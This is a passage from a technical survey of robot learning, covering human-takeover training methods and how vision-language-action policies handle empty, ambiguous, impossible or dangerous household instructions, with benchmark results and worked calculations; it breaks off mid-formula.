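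BEE starts from a VLA policy that stays unchanged and proposes a short sequence of actions. When a person takes over, the program stores both the proposal and what the person did instead. A second network, the correction model, learns to predict the difference between them, along with a spread σᵢ for each dimension i. A small third network then adjusts the VLA policy's proposals to earn more reward, subject to

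(1/D) Σᵢ (aᵢ − âᵢ)² / σᵢ² ≤ 0.3

where aᵢ is the robot's action, âᵢ is the predicted human action, and D is the number of dimensions. If people vary by 1 centimetre in height and 3 centimetres sideways, a deviation of the same size counts nine times as much in height. The contrast is realistic, since the spread of real corrections on the charging task differed by a factor of about three between the most and least consistent joints.

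The tests covered three real tasks (inserting a charger, hanging up a bag of snacks and laying a cloth on a frame) and a simulated one, placing a bowl on a plate. For each real task, every method had 90 episodes of robot time. Zhao, Yan and colleagues compared BEE with the unchanged VLA policy and with RLT, which also learns from takeovers but doesn't model how reliable they are:

| Task | VLA policy alone | RLT | BEE |
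|---|---|---|---|
| Charger | 90% | 58% | 100% |
| Snack bag | 0% | 22% | 85% |
| Cloth | 37% | 73% | 90% |
| Bowl (simulated) | 28% | 77% | 90% |

On the snack bag, replacing the separate spreads with a single limit for each state lowered success considerably, so the separate spreads seem to help. Takeovers can also make a good policy worse. DAgger started from the same VLA policy and imitated the operator's corrections, and its success rate on the charging task fell from 90 to 63 percent. SiLRI and HIL-SERL scored zero on the two tasks where the team tried them, but both had to learn from scratch in a few dozen episodes, so their scores are weak evidence of how they handle takeovers.

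BEE's results also cover success and the amount of human control, but not harm. On the cloth task, the operator was in control for 65 percent of the training steps. Zhao, Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the predicted spread is less reliable where there are few corrections. Rare dangers, such as a hand reaching for the charger, would produce few corrections.

### The first seconds at the controls

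On a humanoid robot, even the start of a takeover is difficult. The operator wears a headset and a motion-capture suit and has to match the robot's posture across dozens of joints, without feeling what its hands touch. *ROVE* (2026), which studied such a robot, divides each takeover into an adaptation stage and a recovery stage. During adaptation, even skilled operators hesitate, pull the hand back or continue the movement that was about to fail. They make progress only in the recovery stage.

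A policy that imitates the whole takeover also learns the operator's hesitation. On both tasks in the study, erasing a whiteboard and putting bread into a toaster, HG-DAgger did worse than a policy trained without takeovers. *ROVE* therefore puts the failure penalty at the end of the adaptation stage, so the fumbling counts as part of the failure. When the penalty was moved to the start of the takeover, with all other settings unchanged, success on the whiteboard task fell from 65 to 50 percent, a difference of only three trials out of 20 per policy. This result also goes against the timing example, where the penalty already came too late. A later penalty helps here because it stops the robot from learning bad steering, but it doesn't help identify the original mistake.

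The method then learns how good each state is, giving more weight to the better outcomes in the recordings. Over three rounds of practice and takeovers, success rose from 45 to 80 percent on the whiteboard and from 57 to 87 percent on the toaster. This optimistic weighting is sensible if most bad outcomes come from the operator's struggles with the equipment, but it can hide danger. Suppose a way of recovering works nine times out of ten and causes a loss of 100 the tenth time. The average loss is 10, but if the estimate gives outcomes above it nine times the weight of outcomes below it, the estimated loss is only 1.2.

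*ROVE* is optimistic, whereas GAINS focuses on the worst outcomes, which is the better choice when the robot is about to act near people. *ROVE* doesn't measure harm, so it can't show whether its optimism causes any. It also sidesteps the problem of how long a supervisor takes to react after noticing danger, because the robot pauses until the operator is ready. Pausing works for a robot at a whiteboard, but not for one holding a tipping pan.

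### A guarantee with an imperfect teacher

Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, prove how well a learner and a mediocre teacher can do together. Earlier methods took control whenever the learner's action differed from the teacher's. This keeps the pair close to the teacher's level, for better or worse. If the teacher always stays behind a slow car, the learner never gets to overtake. The new rule is to take over only if

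V(s) − E[Q(s, a)] > ε

V(s) is the expected return if the teacher keeps control from state s onwards. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the learner's action a comes first and the teacher takes control after that. The difference is what the learner's next action is expected to lose, so the learner may do anything that loses no more than ε. Adding up these small losses over the effective horizon gives

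return of the pair ≥ return of the teacher − (1 − w) ε / (1 − γ)

where w is the share of the disagreement between learner and teacher that falls in states where the teacher has control. With ε = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and w = 0.2, the pair loses at most 8 points compared with the teacher, and nothing prevents it from doing better.

To limit harm, the rule uses r − ηc in place of the reward r, where c is the cost and η is its weight. The bound then becomes

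cost of the pair ≤ cost of the teacher + (1 − w) ε / (η(1 − γ)) + (extra reward of the pair) / η

Suppose the teacher's expected cost is 10, η is 2, and the pair earns 6 points more than the teacher. The pair's cost is then at most 10 + 4 + 3 = 17, within a budget of 25. The last term, 3, is there because the rule allows more harm if it brings enough reward. A careless teacher also weakens the guarantee directly, because the bound includes the teacher's own cost.

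The theorem assumes a fixed teacher whose values V and Q are known, and who applies the rule at every step without delay. In practice, Xue and colleagues estimate the values from runs in which a trained program acts as the teacher. A cook has no such estimates, gets tired and reacts late. With a half-second delay at 10 steps per second, five actions pass without a check, and any one of them may lose far more than ε. If one knocks over a pan of hot oil, even a skilled teacher can do little to repair the harm by taking over afterwards.

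The bound also covers only the pair. For the learner alone, Xue and colleagues prove that the states it visits differ from those the pair visits by at most

w γ / (1 − γ) × the average difference between the learner's and the teacher's action probabilities

If that average difference is 0.01 in total variation distance, then with γ = 0.99 and w = 0.2, the two state distributions differ by at most 0.2. But a supervisor who takes over exactly when they disagree with the robot pushes w towards 1 and the bound towards 0.99. Total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so this bound is almost useless for predicting how the robot would behave on its own. The training record therefore becomes a poorer guide to the unsupervised policy as the supervisor gets better at catching errors.

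To test how well the policy works without help, the system that Lin and colleagues built periodically switches off its automatic assistance for a short window during training, while a person stays ready to stop the robot. The policy passes if it makes enough progress along a demonstrated path without straying too far from it. Several passes in a row make the next windows longer, and straying or a safety stop makes them shorter. On five real tasks, the system averaged 90 percent success with human control below 1 percent, compared with 84 percent success and 54 percent human control for HIL-SERL. However, automatic helpers took over much of the person's work, so the low human control figure doesn't mean that the policy learned with almost no help.

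Such windows could also be used to measure harm, but it would take many of them. A family would need about 300 unassisted unloadings without an accident to be 95 percent confident that the accident rate is below 1 percent. BEE's final policies were tested in 60 trials per task, which were scored on successes, not accidents.

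## What do robots do with instructions that are empty, wrong or impossible?

A household directs an autonomous robot mainly by telling it what to do. Some instructions will be empty, meaningless, impossible in the scene or based on a false premise. Speech recognition can return nothing, a microphone can pick up a remark meant for somebody else, and a parent can ask for a pan that isn't there. The safe default in these cases is to stay still, but the VLA policies researchers have tested rarely do.

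The likely cause is the training data. These policies learn by imitating recordings, each of which pairs an instruction with the movements that carry it out. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a recording begins with an instruction and ends when the task is done. Some teams also delete the moments when the robot doesn't move. The data therefore contain no example of a robot waiting because nobody has asked for anything. A neural network produces an output for every input, and these policies have learned to output only movements.

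### Six policies in one kitchen

Jang and colleagues measured the consequences in LIBERO-Goal, one of four suites in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks. The suite has ten tasks in one kitchen, such as turning on the stove or putting a bowl on a plate. The team tested six checkpoints (saved versions of trained policies) from five model families. They tried every instruction from the same 200 starting states with the same random numbers, so only the instruction differed. After each step, the program checked whether any of the ten tasks was complete. A run counted as holding still only if the arm touched nothing, completed nothing and stayed within 5 centimetres of its starting position for 300 steps.

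With an empty instruction, none of the checkpoints held still in a single run. Five of the six completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5 to 94.0 percent of runs, and "do something" and "xxx" had much the same effect:

| Checkpoint | Requested task completed, real instruction | Any task completed, empty instruction | Any task completed, "do something" | Any task completed, "xxx" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
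| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's version | 96.0% | 43.5% | 51.5% | 49.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, the team's version | 92.5% | 63.0% | 60.5% | 63.0% |
| π₀.₅ | 96.0% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 86.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 34.0% |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% | 68.0% | 64.5% |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

SmolVLA completed almost no tasks, but it still wasn't safe. With an empty instruction, its gripper touched the stove first in 198 of 200 runs. When told to "do something", it touched nothing in 153 runs, but in those runs the arm typically moved 42 centimetres from its starting position, which is far enough to hit somebody at the counter.

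Each policy had a default task when the instruction was empty. π₀.₅, Fast-WAM and Evo-1 most often put the bowl on the plate, while NVIDIA's GR00T most often put it on top of the cabinet. The team's GR00T favoured putting the wine bottle on the rack, but it also turned on the stove in 45 of 200 runs. A cost budget that counts only contact with people would not register turning on the stove, whether or not anybody asked for it. The default is also hard to predict in any one case. When the team repeated GR00T runs from the same starting state with different random noise, the outcome was the same only 47 to 65 percent of the time.

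These policies do respond to language. When the team gave both GR00T checkpoints an instruction for a task other than the one the starting state came from, the checkpoints completed the instructed task in 92.0 and 96.0 percent of runs. With an empty instruction, they completed that task in only 3.0 and 5.0 percent. The instruction therefore determines which task the robot does, but not whether it starts.

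Tests with six impossible instructions, including "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red", confirm this. Neither GR00T checkpoint held still in any run. The team's version completed one of the kitchen's ten tasks in 61.0 percent of runs, and NVIDIA's did so in 73.0 percent. When requests involved objects missing from the kitchen, such as opening a refrigerator, the team's version completed a task in 63.5 percent of runs.

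### Three attempts to make a robot wait

The simplest safeguard is to block all movement when there is no instruction. Jang and colleagues calculated from their existing runs that, for π₀.₅, this would prevent the 188 unrequested tasks that followed an empty instruction, but not the 180 that followed "do something" or the 173 that followed "xxx". They then tested three other remedies.

The first was a prefix, "if no task is given do not move", added to every instruction. None of the six checkpoints held still in any run with the defective inputs tested (empty, "do something" and "xxx"), and three performed unrequested tasks more often than without the prefix. SmolVLA's success rate on real instructions fell from 75.5 to 1.0 percent. The prefix apparently acted as more text for choosing a movement rather than as a condition for moving.

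The second remedy is a gate outside the policy. Before the first movement, the policy plans a short sequence of actions twice, once for the given instruction and once for an empty one, with the same images and random noise. If the difference between the two plans is below a threshold, the instruction has made little or no difference, and the gate keeps the arm still for the whole run. To measure how much plans vary by chance, the team had each policy plan ten times for the same instruction in each of 50 starting states. They set the threshold so that 95 percent of the differences between these plans fell below it. For the team's GR00T, the threshold was 1.18. The median difference from the empty-instruction plan was 2.67 for real instructions and 0.23 for "do something".

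On five of the six checkpoints, the gate kept the arm still in at least 96 percent of runs with empty, neutral or nonsense input, and wrongly blocked at most 5 percent of real instructions. On the sixth, π₀.₅, it let through 10.5 percent of the "do something" runs and 34.0 percent of the "xxx" runs, and blocked 22.0 percent of real instructions. The blocked instructions came mostly from three tasks, one of which was π₀.₅'s usual default. This points to a weakness in the idea behind the gate. If the cook asks for what the robot would have done anyway, the two plans match and the gate blocks a valid request.

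The gate would also pass any impossible instruction that changes the plan enough. How often that happens is unknown, because the gate tests covered only real, empty, neutral and nonsense instructions. Repeating the check during a run would often stop the robot in the middle of a legitimate task. When the team compared the plans of their GR00T for different real instructions 75 steps into a run, 94.6 percent of the pairs differed by less than the gate's threshold.

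The third remedy adds the missing examples to the training data. The team trained GR00T on 200 demonstrations. In about 15 percent of the training samples, they replaced the instruction with an empty string, a neutral sentence or random letters, and made holding still the correct response. They trained three policies this way, each with a different random seed. In 1,800 runs with an empty instruction, "do something" or "xxx", the policies never completed a task, and they touched nothing in at least 98 percent of runs. Success on real instructions stayed above 90 percent.

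The arms often drifted, however, because tiny movements added up over 300 steps. Depending on the input, one policy held still in 87.5 to 100 percent of runs, another in 25 to 81 percent and the third in 1 to 57 percent. All three were trained the same way, so engineers would have to test each newly trained policy.

None of the three fine-tuned policies ever held still when asked for an absent object. They completed a task in 66 to 70 percent of these runs, about as often as GR00T without the extra training. They had learned to recognise text that doesn't look like a task, but not to check whether a task is possible in the scene. Other researchers train policies to refuse such requests or ask about them.

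### The visual shortcut

A policy can choose a task without an instruction because the camera images often give the task away. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained one VLA policy with every instruction hidden and compared it with a policy of the same design that had the instructions. They used all four LIBERO suites:

| Suite | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
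| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

The suites differ in how many tasks share a scene. According to the task files that *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) examined, each scene in the Object suite has one task, as do eight of the nine scenes in Long. All ten Goal tasks share one scene, so a policy that can't tell which task is wanted should succeed about 10 percent of the time, which is very close to the 9.8 percent result.

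Relying on the scene instead of the instruction is called the visual shortcut. Lian and colleagues explain it with Bayes' rule:

π(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) × p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v)

Here v is the images, ℓ is the instruction and a is the action. The fraction is the factor by which the instruction changes the probability of an action. If a scene with a bottle always came with "pick up the bottle" in training, both terms of the fraction are 1 and the instruction changes nothing. If ten tasks are equally common in the scene, p(ℓ | v) is 0.1. An action that fits only the requested task has p(ℓ | a, v) = 1, so the instruction makes it ten times as likely. Using language therefore helps the policy in training only where the images don't determine the task.

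The same policy can follow instructions in one scene and ignore them in another. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested a policy trained on scenes where only the instruction identified the task and scenes where the layout identified it. They swapped the instruction for that of another task. The policy completed the new task in 98 percent of runs where only the instruction identified the task, and in none where the layout did. A family could see its robot obey at a cluttered counter, then find that it always does the same thing at the dishwasher, whatever they ask.

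Some policies rely on the shortcut more than others. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested trained policies without instructions. On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 98.2 percent of the time, compared with 56.6 percent for π₀.₅ and 26.8 percent for the older π₀.

Both teams propose remedies. LangForce adds a training term that rewards the policy when its internal representation of the action makes the instruction easier to predict than the images alone do. This raised success in unfamiliar simulated scenes from 55.2 to 66.5 percent. On a real arm that had to pick up vegetables, success rose from 71 to 97 out of 120 trials. The method of Fang and colleagues works while the robot is running and exaggerates the effect of the instruction:

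a = a₀ + ω(a_ℓ − a₀)

where a₀ is the planned action without an instruction, a_ℓ is the planned action with it, and ω is greater than 1. This helps the robot choose the right task, but it doesn't make it wait. If the instruction is empty, a_ℓ and a₀ are practically the same, and the formula returns the default action.

### Why a garbled instruction may hardly lower the score

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies under seven kinds of change, including rewritten instructions. For example, "Push the plate to the front of the stove" became a request to "propel the flat surface used for holding food" towards the cooking area. Rewriting the instructions lowered success by 25.3 percentage points on average, the second-smallest drop of the seven. OpenVLA-OFT did better than most, with its success rate falling from 97.1 to 81.5 percent.

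Despite this result, two further tests suggest that the policy does not understand unusual wording. When Fei and colleagues removed the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object suite. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, its success rate fell almost to zero, and in most of the runs they examined, the arm went for the original object.

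A robot that ignores language can appear to understand it because of how tests are usually scored. Suppose a robot has learned to fetch only soup in a scene, and it does so 95 percent of the time whatever the instruction. If a tester types "xxx" and still checks whether the soup ends up in the basket, the robot scores 95 percent, while a robot that correctly stayed still would score zero.

In a scene with many tasks, the same scoring can hide how much the robot does. After an empty instruction, the team's GR00T completed some task in 63.0 percent of runs, but it completed the task that LIBERO checks for in only 6.5 percent. To distinguish a robot that does almost nothing from one that does a different task, testers have to swap the target, check every task that the scene allows and record whether the arm moved.

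Scores on rewritten instructions have since improved. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 91.2 percent on the language part of LIBERO-Plus, the best result in its comparison. But without a test that swaps the target, we can't tell whether the model reads instructions better or has learned a stronger shortcut.

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced an instruction to put salad dressing in a basket with "xxx" or random letters, and the robot arm followed nearly the same path. When they kept the original instruction but removed the bottle of dressing, the arm grasped at the empty spot. When they put a can of soup there, it picked up the soup. These are individual examples, so they don't show how common the behaviour is.

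### Failing is not the same as refusing

A robot that doesn't complete an impossible task may have stopped, or it may have tried and failed. Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) designed *ConflictVLA-Bench* to distinguish the two. They wrote 1,413 defective instructions based on LIBERO tasks. Some contradicted themselves, and others named an absent object, wrongly assumed where an object was or asked for something physically impossible. They ran eight policies on each instruction from five starting states and compared every run with the same policy's run on the valid instruction.

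The policies often completed the original task even when the instruction was defective. OpenVLA did so in 22.5 percent of runs, compared with 78.7 percent when the instruction was valid. The figures were 77.2 and 94.5 percent for π₀.₅, which self-contradictory instructions barely affected.

Hou and colleagues then looked at runs in which a policy failed with the defective instruction but succeeded with the valid one. Depending on the policy, the arm still made on average 59 to 74 percent of its normal approach towards the object, and its movements were only 13 to 37 percent smaller. They call this pattern "Failed Persistence". They also report that the first 20 steps were on average 65 to 85 percent similar to the normal path. This is weaker evidence than the size of the movements, which would shrink by nearly 100 percent if the arm had stopped. On their similarity formula, an arm that never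 moves would still score at least 74 percent if the normal path covers 6 centimetres in those steps at a steady speed.

A prompt to check the instruction first did not reliably help. With π₀-FAST, it lowered completion after defective instructions by 20.8 points but also success on valid instructions by 38.8 points. The prompt seems to have disrupted the policy in general, much as the prefix did with SmolVLA.

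### From simulation to a real kitchen

There is some evidence that the visual shortcut also affects real robots. Fang and colleagues trained π₀.₅ on a real arm with 20 demonstrations of one task in a scene and only one of each alternative. In a scene with three identical cups in a row, the arm learned mainly to take the middle one. When asked for the left or the right cup, it touched the correct one in only 20 and 30 percent of trials, respectively. The team deliberately made the training data lopsided and ran ten trials per instruction, so these figures are not an estimate of how often household robots would make this mistake.

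None of these studies includes results from a real robot given an empty or impossible instruction. Jang and colleagues' results all come from one simulated kitchen and from policies tuned on LIBERO's small set of tasks. A policy trained in hundreds of homes would see many tasks in similar scenes, which should weaken the visual shortcut. It would probably still start moving without a valid request, because more recordings of completed tasks add no examples of waiting.

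The simulations also did not measure harm or how often defective instructions reach a robot in daily use. Suppose the kitchen robot's microphone passes on one stray remark a day, and the robot completes some task after 60 percent of these remarks. It would then complete about four unrequested tasks a week. Putting a bowl on a plate would only be a nuisance, but lighting a stove in an empty kitchen could start a fire.

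## When should a robot ask, refuse or act on an unclear instruction?

A robot that can hold still also needs a way to determine when it should. Suppose somebody says "put the bowl in the microwave". If there is a plastic bowl and a ceramic one on the counter, the instruction could reasonably mean either, so the robot should ask. If there is no bowl, it should decline and say why. If the person specifies the metal bowl, the request is clear and feasible, but the robot should refuse because it could start a fire.

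Everyday instructions often leave out details. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) notes that a command like "clean this up" doesn't specify what to move, where, how or when. An instruction can also be partly ambiguous and partly infeasible. With a metal, a plastic and a ceramic bowl on the counter, the robot should rule out the metal one and ask about the other two. Pourasghari, Sadidpour and Roustaei (2026), in *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark*, labelled ambiguity and infeasibility separately for 258 instructions about photographs of homes and offices. They marked 23 as ambiguous and 13 as infeasible, including one that was both.

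### Asking when more than one option remains

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced KnowNo, which uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, and proposes four possible next actions, A to D. The program adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it gives each letter is that option's confidence. Comparing letters avoids a bias against options that take more words to describe.
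3. Engineers collect N example instructions for which they know the right option. The score of each example is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, with the rank k calculated as for the circle around the cook's hand.
4. For a new instruction, the robot keeps every option whose score is no higher than the threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

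With 99 examples and an allowed error of 10 percent, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.3. For "put the bowl in the microwave", the model might give the plastic bowl 0.55, the metal bowl 0.38, and the other three options 0.07 between them. Both bowls remain, so the robot asks. If the plastic bowl had 0.75 and the metal one 0.2, the robot would use the plastic bowl without asking.

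The method guarantees that the options the robot keeps include the right one for at least 90 percent of new instructions. If people always answer correctly and the robot can carry out every action, it also completes at least 90 percent of its tasks. Ren and colleagues calibrate with 400 examples and a slightly stricter threshold, so that the 90 percent guarantee holds for 99 percent of calibration sets instead of only on average. Labelling 400 single-step examples takes about an hour and a half.

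In an office kitchen, a mobile robot using KnowNo chose the right plan in 87 percent of trials, against a target of 85 percent, and asked for help in 67 percent. When it never asked, it chose the right plan in only 62 percent. With help, it still completed only 76 percent of the tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. In a test without the physical robot, a weaker language model also reached 87 percent but needed help in 86 percent of cases, because conformal prediction makes up for a poorer model by triggering more requests for help.

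The guarantee also assumes that new instructions resemble the calibration examples. If a household starts using the robot for a new kind of task, coverage falls according to the same formula as for changed failures. Even without such a change, the 90 percent target is an average over all instructions, so if one instruction in twenty involves a knife, the robot could get every one of those wrong and still meet the target.

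### Fewer needless questions

KnowNo's help rate doesn't show whether the questions were necessary. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) therefore counted how often a robot asked about a clear instruction, and how often it was overconfident or wrong when it didn't ask. The paper's method first builds a library of 400 tasks. For each task, a language model receives the options people consider valid and explains why they are valid. Given a new instruction, the robot looks up the three most similar tasks and uses their explanations as examples for its own reasoning. It can then choose its options directly or apply conformal prediction to them.

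They compared the methods on 200 household instructions, using GPT-4 and a target of 85 percent where conformal prediction applied. Success here means that the options the robot kept included what the person wanted:

| Method | Success | Asked | Asked about a clear instruction | Wrong when it didn't ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Introspective planning, conformal | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
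| Introspective planning, direct | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

The last column matters most for safety. KnowNo came within half a point of its target, yet more than a third of its unassisted decisions were wrong. This is possible because the target covers all instructions, including the many for which the robot asked for help.

Judging from the percentages, 78 of the 200 instructions were clear, so a perfect robot would have asked about the other 122, or 61 percent. Both versions of introspective planning came close to that rate. The direct version did best on every measure except the total number of questions, but it has no guarantee, and engineers can't set its error rate in advance. Liang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between performance and a guarantee.

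Asking can also be dangerous if the robot offers unsafe options. In a separate test on safety-critical instructions, 64 percent of KnowNo's option sets contained an unsafe option, compared with 6 percent for direct introspective planning. KnowNo carries out whichever option the person picks, so if a distracted cook answers "metal", the robot puts the metal bowl in the microwave. The robot should rule out dangerous options before it asks, and check the answer before acting on it.

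Researchers have since tried to make robots ask fewer or more useful questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) accounts for conformal prediction when training the language model, which produced smaller option sets and fewer requests for help than the baselines. *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) lets the robot resolve an ambiguity over several turns of dialogue before it acts.

### When the robot understands but can't do it

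KnowNo assumes that the robot can execute any plan it chooses. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop this assumption by taking the options from the robot's own policy. Their system draws ten movement sequences from the policy and predicts the outcome of each with a learned simulator. A vision-language model describes the outcomes, and these descriptions and "none of the above" become the options. If one outcome remains after calibration, the robot acts. If several remain, it asks. If only "none of the above" remains, it requests a human takeover and learns from the takeover.

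The policy may propose too few options to reveal that an instruction is ambiguous. Suppose somebody asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten sequences the policy proposes put it in the right-hand hole. A model that only compares the outcomes tends to accept the right-hand hole with high confidence. Yuan and colleagues' system first lists what the person could mean, including that they might be left-handed, and gives each possibility a probability, so "none of the above" gets a share of the confidence.

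In one experiment, a real robot arm received 20 ambiguous instructions about putting a cup into one of two bins. With an earlier method that lacked calibration, the robot acted and failed in 40 percent of trials. With calibrated asking, it acted and failed in 10 percent, succeeded in 65 percent and correctly requested a takeover in the other 25 percent.

After the robot learned from the takeovers, its success rate rose to 80 percent, but failed actions doubled to 20 percent because it stopped asking for help. On clear instructions, failed actions rose from 5 to 10 percent. Together, these increases are only three extra failures in 40 trials, so they may be due to chance. Still, success rate alone is a poor measure, because a failed action near someone's hand might do damage and a request for help does not. The method's guarantee assumes that the simulator predicts every outcome correctly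 and that the descriptions are accurate.

### What asking costs

A question only helps if the person's answer leads the robot to the right object. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, tested this with crowdsourced answers about 120 scenes, each containing several similar objects. Their method asks about the property with the highest information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty:

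IG(a) = H(C) − H(C | a)

Here H(C) is the uncertainty about which of the candidates C the person wants, and H(C | a) is the average uncertainty left after an answer about property a. With four equally likely mugs, H(C) is 2 bits. If two are red and two are blue, asking about colour gains 1 bit and leaves two mugs. If each has different text on it, asking about the text gains 2 bits and identifies the mug. When two properties offer the same gain, the method asks about the one people remember better. In a survey of 1,200 people, they usually remembered text or colour best, and they remembered size least for almost every kind of object.

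These questions led to the right object in 88.5 percent of cases, compared with 79.4 percent when a vision-language model phrased the question freely and 73.7 percent when the model had to pick a single property itself. People found this last kind easier to answer than the freely phrased questions, although one example, "Which color book would you like?", doesn't tell the person which colours are available. Some of the errors may have come from the model that interpreted the answers.

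Wrong answers lower the success rate that KnowNo can guarantee. Suppose KnowNo's set of options includes the right one for 90 percent of instructions, the robot asks for help with two-thirds of them, and 11.5 percent of the answers lead to the wrong object. The guaranteed success rate then falls from 90 to about 82 percent. Terashima and colleagues asked only one question per scene and didn't test whether the robot could recover from a wrong answer.

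A family that gave 30 clear instructions a day would get about 15 unnecessary questions from KnowNo, at the rate Liang and colleagues measured, and about 2 from the conformal version of introspective planning. Someone who gets 15 unnecessary questions a day may well start ignoring all of the robot's questions, including the one about the metal bowl. None of these studies followed people long enough to test this. Yuan and colleagues count a question as a single time step of human effort, which probably understates the delay.

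People don't necessarily dislike being asked, however. In *CLARA*, Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues (2026) had six people give vague instructions such as "tidy the desk up" to systems that produced a picture of the result. When a chatbot asked about their wishes before the same image model drew the picture, the average rating for matching their intention rose from 1.40 to 2.97 out of 5, and satisfaction from 1.30 to 3.17. The sample was very small, and nobody had to wait for a physical robot while it asked questions.

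### Declining the impossible

Asking which option a person prefers is pointless if no answer would make the instruction feasible. In *RationalVLA*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot policy to reject such instructions. They collected 14,412 of them for a simulated arm at a desk and held back 159 for testing. The instructions have six kinds of defect: a colour or texture missing from the scene, a missing shape or size, a missing object, a movement the arm can't make, a danger, or no connection to the task. Many are altered versions of valid instructions. For example, "go push the blue block" became a request to push a nonexistent orange block.

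The policy combines a large model with a smaller network that moves the arm. The large model takes the instruction and the image and outputs either an acting marker, which carries a representation of the goal to the smaller network, or a rejection marker, which signals that network to stop. Because there is only one rejection marker, the robot responds the same way to dangerous and impossible requests.

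In the main test, each run began with a defective instruction, followed by up to five valid tasks in unfamiliar wording. These are the success rates on the first valid task, with and without the defective instruction before it:

| System | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| RationalVLA | 80.9% | 74.3% |
| GPT-4o as a check before a separate policy | 65.2% | 64.3% |

RationalVLA did better overall, but it lost 6.6 points when given a defective instruction, while the system with a separate check lost only 0.9. RationalVLA's advantage seems to come mainly from understanding unfamiliar wording rather than from rejecting defective instructions more reliably. On a real arm, it completed 80 percent of the valid tasks that followed a defective instruction, compared with 8.3 percent for the system with the separate check. That system completed only 16.7 percent of real tasks even without a defective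 instruction.

These scores count only the tasks that come afterwards, so they don't give a refusal rate. A robot that reached for the missing orange block could still score well if it didn't disturb anything. The scores also don't give a false refusal rate, because rejecting a valid task gets the same score as dropping the block.

### Refusing the dangerous

A dangerous request can be just as easy to carry out as a safe one. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs of scenes that require almost the same movement but differ in their consequences. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray or on a stove. In another, it hands a baby a toy or a knife. The benchmark covers 51 tasks, and the main tests use ten pairs.

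After training only on the safe versions, the VLA policy π₀ completed 36 percent of the safe tasks and 33 percent of the dangerous ones, for which it could reuse the same movements. The 33 percent understates the problem, because the robot reached a point where the harm was about to happen in 61 percent of the dangerous runs. It often failed only because its grip slipped or it missed slightly. Hou and colleagues likewise found with impossible instructions that failing a task does not mean the robot refused it.

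Chen, Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. The first is a separate vision-language model that checks the scene and the instruction and freezes the arm if it detects a danger. Across seven kinds of hazard, it caught an average of 77 percent of the dangerous cases and wrongly stopped 10 percent of the safe ones. It caught every electrical and fire hazard, but also stopped a third of the safe tasks in the fire category. It caught no threats to property, such as throwing away valuables.

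A false refusal rate of 10 percent is high for a home, where dangerous requests are rare, and most families would look for a way to switch the checking model off. Suppose a family gives 30 instructions a day and one in a thousand is dangerous. The model would wrongly refuse three instructions a day and correctly refuse one about every six weeks, or roughly 130 false refusals for each correct one.

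The other remedy is to train the policy on examples of refusing, in which the arm starts the task but returns to its resting position before any harm is imminent. With equal numbers of refusals and safe demonstrations, π₀ completed only 4 percent of the dangerous tasks in simulation, and its success on safe tasks stayed at 36 percent. Most of the remaining failures came from pairs that were hard to tell apart, such as those involving a baby or food.

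The effect was even larger in tests on a real arm, which used harmless stand-ins and a soft dummy for the baby. Completion of dangerous tasks fell from 39.6 to 0.4 percent, while success on safe tasks went from 46.0 to 47.4 percent. This suggests false refusals were rare, but the average depends heavily on one task, discarding a cigarette, where success rose from 37 to 55 percent. Without it, average success on safe tasks falls from about 48 to 46 percent. That drop is small and could be chance. The false refusal rate is also unknown, because a failed safe task might be a refusal or a fumble.

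Training on refusals looks like the better remedy on these numbers. However, the training refusals came from the same kinds of scenario as the tests, so the results don't show whether the robot would refuse a request involving a danger it had never seen. A general model that checks each request might be more likely to catch such requests.

### The case for acting without asking

A robot could avoid many questions by choosing the reading that would do the least harm if wrong. Suppose it has a plastic bowl and a metal bowl and hears "place the bowl in the microwave". Ren and colleagues think the robot should ask which bowl to use. Liang and colleagues count this kind of instruction as clear, because only the plastic bowl is safe, so they think the robot should take that one without asking.

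The general argument is that a question is worthwhile only if

p × L > q

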